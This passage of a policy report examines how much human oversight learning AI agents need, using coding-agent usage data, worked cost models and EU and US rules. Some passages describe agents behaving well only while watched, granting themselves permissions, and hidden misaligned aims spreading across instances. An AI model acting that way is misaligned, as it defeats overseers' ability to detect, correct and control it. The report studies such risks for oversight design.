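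Finally, an agent might earn autonomy through its record. In a September 2026 speech reported by Mondaq, Kate Jones, who heads the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, compared an agent to a new member of staff. The employee starts as an apprentice, with tightly defined tasks and every result checked, and later works independently within a set remit. Her comparison doesn't specify how long a record must be, or what happens if the agent keeps changing.

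### How much people oversee agents now

The fullest data on actual practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and about a million actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

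Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just come from users discovering the settings. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted the right turns.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. In the other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where step-by-step approval is least practical. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

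Only 0.8% of these actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, seemed impossible to undo. That average is reassuring, but Anthropic's example of such an action is an email to a customer, so by this standard the refund agent does something irreversible in almost every case.

People keep more control over aims than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten agent actions.

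### When review becomes a habit

Requiring people to approve every action can make them careless. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the rate had reached 97% by August. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

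An experiment in the August report is better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced one of the agent's requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which a program checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so developers might refuse more often when working on their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

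The same users who approve 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and users can judge a plan against what they wanted. A company with limited staff time may therefore get more from having people review plans than from having them review individual steps.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch off the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing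 different work.

Anthropic argues from its data that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause delay without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The evidence supports the case against approving every action better than it supports this alternative. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that mature systems for monitoring agents at the scale of their use don't yet exist. Coding is also unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

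### Six hundred clean cases

How long a record should an agent need before people stop reviewing each case? The refund desk can serve as an illustration, with invented costs. Suppose a serious error, such as sending one customer's details to another, costs the shop $500. A reviewer catches 80% of serious errors and costs $2 a case. If $p$ is the error rate, review pays for itself when

$$0.8 \times p \times 500 > 2,$$

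which means when $p$ is above 0.5%.

The shop doesn't know $p$, but a clean record limits how high it can plausibly be. The chance of $n$ independent cases without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 600 clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%, and the shop can stop reviewing every case. At 200 cases a day, an agent that doesn't change reaches 600 clean cases in three days.

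Suppose the agent's notes or weights change every night, and the shop evaluates each version from scratch. No version handles more than 200 cases, so the bound never falls below 1.5%. The shop therefore keeps reviewing every case, which costs $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the reviews prevent only $80 worth of errors a day.

Even an agent with an error rate of only 0.1% has just a 55% chance, roughly, of getting through 600 cases without an error. After a single error, the shop would need about 950 cases in total to reach the same bound. But a shop that cares only about average costs could stop sooner. If it starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the expected rate after $n$ clean cases is $1/(n+2)$, which drops below 0.5% after 199 cases. An agent updated every night would pass this easier test around closing time, shortly before the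 next version replaced it.

The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually finds every error. If only the reviewer can find them, and she misses one in five, the shop needs 750 clean cases instead of 600.

If the shop's reviewer were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, review would save money only at error rates above about 2.9%. The shop would again stop reviewing after 750 apparently clean cases, but the agent could still be making almost six serious errors a day, at a cost of nearly $3,000. Stopping can make financial sense simply because the review is poor, and in that case it is no evidence that the agent is safe. Before relying on a clean record, the shop should plant some errors and measure how many its reviewers catch.

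### How much of a record carries over

Judging each version afresh is too strict if an update changes very little. Ignoring updates is too lenient. One compromise is to count old cases at a discount. Suppose each update leaves old cases with a share $w$ of their previous value as evidence. At 200 new cases a day, the record can then never be worth more than

$$200\,(1 + w + w^2 + \dots) = \frac{200}{1-w}$$

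cases. To get past 600, the agent needs a $w$ of more than two thirds. At 90%, it passes 600 on the fourth day. At 50%, its record never exceeds 400 cases, however long it works.

There is no formula for choosing $w$. A note that one courier is on strike should leave $w$ close to 1. If the model's weights change in a way nobody can interpret, the shop has little basis for choosing any value. Users of coding agents may already carry trust over from one model to the next without thinking about it. The longest turns in Anthropic's data grew steadily longer as new models came out, which suggests that users didn't start building trust from scratch with each one.

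The shop can do better by measuring what the update changed. The new version's error rate can't be higher than the old version's rate plus the rate at which the new version goes wrong where the old one was right. Suppose the old version had 1,200 clean cases, which puts its error rate below 0.25%. The shop then gives the new version 1,200 past cases with learning switched off. If it makes no new serious errors on them, the added rate is also below 0.25%, and the total is below 0.5%. (The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence instead of 95%.)

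Staff only need to read the cases that the two versions decide differently. If there are 30, reading them costs $60, and running the test costs $24 at two cents a conversation. The total is $84 for each nightly update, compared with $400 for reviewing a day's work. The shop should always compare new versions with the version that produced the record, because small differences between updates add up. Feng and colleagues' faster renewal after minor updates could work the same way, provided that "minor" is judged by changes in the agent's decisions, not by the number of words or weights changed.

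Past cases can't show how the new version handles a type of fraud that first appears next month. Real cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. Six hundred requests over three quiet days in March are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the January rush, and 50 claims from one group of fraudsters may amount to a single test. A record is therefore a better reason to review fewer cases, perhaps one in ten, than to review none.

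### Why a clean record can't rule out disasters

Suppose the agent could also leak the shop's whole customer database, which would cost $5 million. With the same reviewer, checking each case is worth the cost if the chance of a leak is above one in two million per case. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is lower would take six million cases without a leak, which the refund desk would need about 82 years to handle.

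Pooling cases from 500 shops would cut the time needed to 60 days, but only if every shop used the same version of the agent throughout. A learning agent would change many times in that period.

Relying on the agent's record has more serious problems than the number of cases. An average is a poor guide if one loss would bankrupt the shop, or if it would fall on customers who never agreed to the risk. A record also covers only conditions that have already occurred. If the agent had acquired a goal that conflicted with the shop's, it might behave well for as long as people reviewed its work, and its clean cases would then be weak evidence of how it would behave without review.

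Reviewing every case wouldn't solve this either, because reviewers who almost never see a dangerous request tend to stop looking for one. It is safer to make the disaster impossible. The refund agent doesn't need to export the customer database, so the shop can withhold that permission however good the agent's record is. The case against full autonomy is most persuasive here, because an agent that could grant itself new permissions could remove that limit.

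### What should set the degree

For ordinary faults, the shop has to decide how often to check the agent. Suppose new faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ a day, each costs $\ell$ dollars a day until somebody finds it, and a check costs $K$ dollars and finds every fault. If the shop checks every $T$ days, a fault lasts $T/2$ days on average. The daily cost is therefore about

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda \ell T}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda \ell}}.$$

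Suppose a fault causes 20 wrong refunds a day at $50 each, so $\ell$ is $1,000, and a check costs $60. A frozen agent might develop a new fault once in 1,000 days, because customers or couriers change. The shop should then check it about every 11 days. If learning makes new faults ten times as frequent, the shop should check about every three and a half days. On these invented figures, the learning agent needs only about three times as many checks as the frozen one, because the best checking frequency grows with the square root of the fault rate.

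The formula also shows how an agent's features affect the oversight it needs. Severe or irreversible harm raises $\ell$. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who approves it. Speed also raises $\ell$, while narrow permissions cap it.

When an agent learns in deployment, large updates probably make faults more frequent or more serious. If the supplier shares updates among 500 shops, a fault costs $500,000 a day instead of $1,000, and the best interval between checks falls to less than four hours. Few suppliers could check a live agent that often, so testing each shared update before release makes more sense.

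If readable notes on an agent's updates cut the cost of a check from $60 to $15, the shop should check twice as often, and its total daily cost still halves. Opaque updates make each check more expensive, so the formula gives fewer checks for the agents the shop understands least. This is a good reason not to set oversight by cost alone.

The table applies these factors to the refund agent and two other imaginary agents. One is a reading assistant that finds and summarises articles for one researcher. The other is a server agent that repairs a company's live computer systems. The agent's supplier updates its weights every day using data from many companies.

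| | Reading assistant | Refund agent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely serious harm | A misleading summary | Wrong payments, or a customer's details disclosed | Lost data, or services down for thousands of people |
| Can people undo it? | Usually | Payments sometimes, disclosures no | Only with good backups |
| Permissions | Read articles, write drafts | Pay up to $100, write to customers | Change and delete live systems |
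| Speed | A few summaries a day | 200 cases a day | Hundreds of commands an hour |
| Updates | Small, readable, private | Small, readable, private, but many | Possibly large, opaque, shared |
| Approval before actions | None | Refunds above $100 | The plan, and anything that deletes data |
| Checks on what it learns | The researcher reads its notes now and then | Staff check new notes and replay old cases twice a week | The supplier tests every update, then releases it to a few companies first |
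| Monitoring and stopping | The researcher reads the drafts | Alerts, a random sample of cases, a cap on hourly payments | Constant automatic monitoring, with staff on call who can cut its access |

The server agent would need approval for its plans and deletions even if its weights were frozen, because those actions can do severe damage. Because it learns, its updates also need testing. The refund agent's twice-weekly checks follow from the invented figures above, and a real shop would have to estimate its own figures. All these arrangements assume that the law doesn't require more oversight.

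The right amount of oversight also changes over time. If the refund agent does well for months, the shop might review a smaller sample or raise the limit to $150. The shop should increase oversight again whenever the agent gets a new permission, its approval rate moves unexpectedly, or the supplier changes how the agent learns. If the supplier starts training the agent's weights on star ratings from 500 shops, the agent will need the same checks on learning as the server agent, even though it still can't pay more than $100 without asking.

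## What laws and developers' own rules require

European law would leave most decisions about overseeing the refund agent to the shop. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that these are either safety components of regulated products or systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Paying refunds is not on the list. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission advises that the Act's ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

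Suppose the same supplier also sells an agent that ranks job applicants. The agent keeps notes on past cases, and the supplier updates its weights weekly using managers' hiring decisions. Recruitment is on the list, so this agent is high-risk. Under the Act, the supplier is the agent's provider and a shop that uses it is a deployer.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market have a grace period, which under the original Act ends if their design changes significantly. If an agent learns in deployment, someone will have to decide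 whether a year of updates amounts to a significant design change.

### Human oversight and feedback loops

Article 14 of the Act, as amended and published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the autonomy and the context. It does not require a person to approve every action. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand what the system can do, notice unexpected behaviour, overrule its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not keep a tired reviewer attentive.

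The provider has to identify these measures before the system goes on the market, but the recruitment agent keeps learning, so an accurate description of it may be wrong within months. Article 14 also covers reversing a system's output but doesn't mention reversing what it has learned. A provider could therefore comply with the wording and still give a shop no way to delete a bad note the agent has saved.

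Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose two groups contain equally good applicants, but the agent shortlists 60 people from one and 40 from the other. Managers hire one in ten from each shortlist, so six of the ten new employees come from the first group. If the agent learns from who got hired, its own bias looks like evidence that the first group is stronger. The supplier could test for this by shortlisting some applicants at random. The refund agent's notes form a similar loop, but that agent is not high-risk, so Article 15 does not require anyone to break it.

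The same article requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret its provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. A gradual decline caused by learning could do as much damage as a sudden fault and would be harder to notice.

### When a learned change creates a new system

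Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

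Under the original text of Article 43(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change that a system learns is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The Omnibus amended parts of Article 43, but Schnurr, writing after the political agreement on the Omnibus, still relies on this exemption.

Suppose the supplier states in its documentation that it will retrain the recruitment agent weekly, keep accuracy above 90%, and keep the shortlisting rates for men and women within three percentage points of each other. An update within these limits needs no new assessment, but one that widens the gap to five points probably does. In practice, the supplier would have to test each update before release and discard any that fell outside the limits.

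The exemption also gives providers a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice. Providers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body approves the limits beforehand. A plan that allowed accuracy to fall to 60% would cover almost any change, but it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to keep accuracy at an appropriate level.

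The Act is less clear about new notes in the agent's memory. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which a note doesn't change. But Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, and an agent that rereads its notes does this. The exemption therefore plausibly covers notes if the provider planned for them. A provider can't predict every note, but it can specify what the agent may write about, who reads the notes, and which tests the agent must pass each week.

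The table gives the most likely reading of several changes.

| Change to the recruitment agent | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly weight update stays within the documented limits | No | The provider planned it |
| A weekly update exceeds the limits | Probably | It was not planned and affects compliance |
| The agent writes a note under a documented procedure | Probably not | The provider planned the procedure |
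| A note leads the agent to reject people from one district | Possibly | It may cause discrimination that the plan did not allow |
| A shop adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably, and the shop becomes the provider | It adds a function and new risks |
| The agent starts rating existing staff without being told to | Unclear | Its behaviour has changed, but its documents have not |

These answers are uncertain partly because the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. The last case is difficult because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states. Schnurr considers the rules poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Even the refund agent could take on high-risk work this way if, for example, it kept notes on which colleagues reverse its decisions and a manager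 used those notes to decide whom to promote.

Many small changes could also add up to a substantial modification, even if none is substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, but warns that the checks would add to providers' work. Like a limit on drift, each check should measure the total change since the first assessment.

### Trials and monitoring after release

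Releasing an update to a few users first is a sensible precaution, but its legal status is unclear. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a trial of a new version inside an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. Suppliers of high-risk systems can run such trials under a regulated procedure that requires a plan, registration, supervision by an authority and the informed consent of the people involved. A supplier that tries each weekly update on a tenth of its customers might have to meet these requirements every week.

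The Act also requires monitoring after sale, which it defines as collecting and reviewing experience of a system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This covers faults caused by learning as well as those present from the start. But the supplier may be unable to see these faults if each shop keeps its agent's notes private. Schnurr finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The supplier's contracts should therefore require access to logs and notice of any changes to the system.

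Gradual drift is also hard to report as an incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the recruitment agent could qualify. But if the agent has become slightly less fair every week, the incident may have no clear date. A fixed limit, such as the three-point gap in shortlisting rates, would at least give the supplier a date on which to act.

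### Medical devices that change by plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers set out future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks makers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. Makers should also say whether the changes will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same ones.

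If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed procedure. A change outside the plan falls under the usual rules and may need a new application. The European rules for the recruitment agent also rely on advance planning, but the provider checks its own plan.

This approach works best for changes that a maker can describe precisely. For example, the maker of a program that reads heart scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and state the accuracy the new version must reach. A plan for an agent to learn whatever seems useful from 200 conversations a day would be much harder to approve. The supplier could instead list the kinds of lessons the agent may learn, such as which couriers lose parcels, and exclude everything else.

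Even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes an imaginary hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarms after surgery. The first system's maker retrains it under a change control plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system, which nobody has changed, was calibrated to the old ratings, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The example shows why a plan should also cover other systems that use the updated system's output, though it is not evidence of how often such plans fail.

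### Rules written for fixed models

The high-risk rules depend on what people use a system for. Other rules depend on the model itself, and learning in deployment makes these harder to apply. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both decide which models need stricter rules by how much computing power was used to train them. If each user's copy can gain abilities after release, training compute becomes a poorer guide to which models need those rules, and there may eventually be as many different models as users. An audit before release would not show what a copy later learned in a university laboratory.

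The amount of computing power can be a poor guide to how much a copy has changed. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that significantly modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider, and the suggested threshold is a third of the original training computation. Suppose a shop has its own copy of a model with 100 billion weights, which took $10^{25}$ operations to train. The copy trains once on each of its 200 daily conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, or 73 million tokens a year. Using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, a year of learning takes

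$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 7.3 \times 10^7 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The copy would need about 76,000 years to reach the threshold, but its refund decisions could change within weeks.

Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable for what a copy learns. In his example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by using it in a certain way. The insurance agent caused the change but may be the least able to detect it, while the developer, which knows the most about the model, no longer controls it. It would be reasonable to share liability according to who could have prevented the change, which would often include a supplier that decides what its product may learn from.

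Regulators could monitor individual copies of a model or limit how developers let their models change. Wilf-Townsend warns that constant monitoring could invade users' privacy. He acknowledges that continual learning may turn out to be little more than better memory, in which case existing rules might be enough.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes a similar view of rules based on models. It argues that a model's abilities increasingly depend on things added after training, such as tools, extra computing time and restricted data, and that learning could add to this. It proposes monitoring after release, as well as rules for companies that build AI systems, agents' permissions and identities, and cloud providers. It does not propose abandoning tests of the model, and concedes that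 some of the alternatives may prove impractical.

Wilf-Townsend is less confident about rules for companies, because important changes may happen after a model has left its developer. A rule that the supplier must test every update can still work if a copy learns on the supplier's servers, but the supplier may never see the update if the copy learns on a customer's own computer.

Better rules would also need better oversight tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a nonbinding research agenda published in July with more than 100 contributors, calls for research on monitoring agents in real time and intervening while they run. It also calls for ways to identify agents so that people can trace their actions, and to verify oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. A learning agent's identity would have to include a version number, because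 investigators could otherwise trace an action to the right agent but test a later version. The consensus adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers also need stronger incentives to use them.

### What developers require of themselves

Leading developers have published frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that accounts for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness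 Framework of April 2025 covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, and changes in how OpenAI deploys a model that make earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable.

A change from learning could trigger any of these rules if it was large enough or had built up for long enough. A time limit is more likely to catch gradual drift, because nobody has to notice the drift first. But these triggers mainly concern what a model can do. An agent that became more willing to deceive people, without becoming better at it, might not trigger them. A refund agent that became too generous would not trigger them either, so a shop cannot rely on a developer's framework to decide when to retest its agent.

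Company reports on particular models show a similar gap. In May 2026 Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* examined whether such reports considered bad aims that arise in a few instances of a model and spread during use. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos did so explicitly. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 contained evidence about monitoring, but neither discussed spread. The reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 did not discuss it either. The review predates GPT-6 Astra and other newer models.

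Redwood cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, as an example of a trait spreading after a model's release. The trait was conspicuous and Grok was not pursuing a secret plan, so this is only weak evidence that the same could happen with hidden aims. Redwood thinks hidden aims are unlikely to spread this way in current models, but expects the risk to grow as models become more capable and keep more of what they learn.

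Anthropic's main reason for not worrying about spread was that Mythos was not good enough at carrying out long plans in secret. Redwood largely agrees but doubts this will stay true for long. It also doubts that a good record with earlier models would be enough, because a more capable model may succeed at something earlier models never tried. There might also be no early failures to serve as a warning, since an instance with a bad aim might wait for a good opportunity before trying to spread it.

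Redwood also criticises Anthropic for leaving this analysis out of its overall risk assessment. It wants Anthropic to treat spread as a separate risk and to consider whether a model's motives stay the same throughout deployment. For a model that learns, this would mean repeating the assessment as the model changes.
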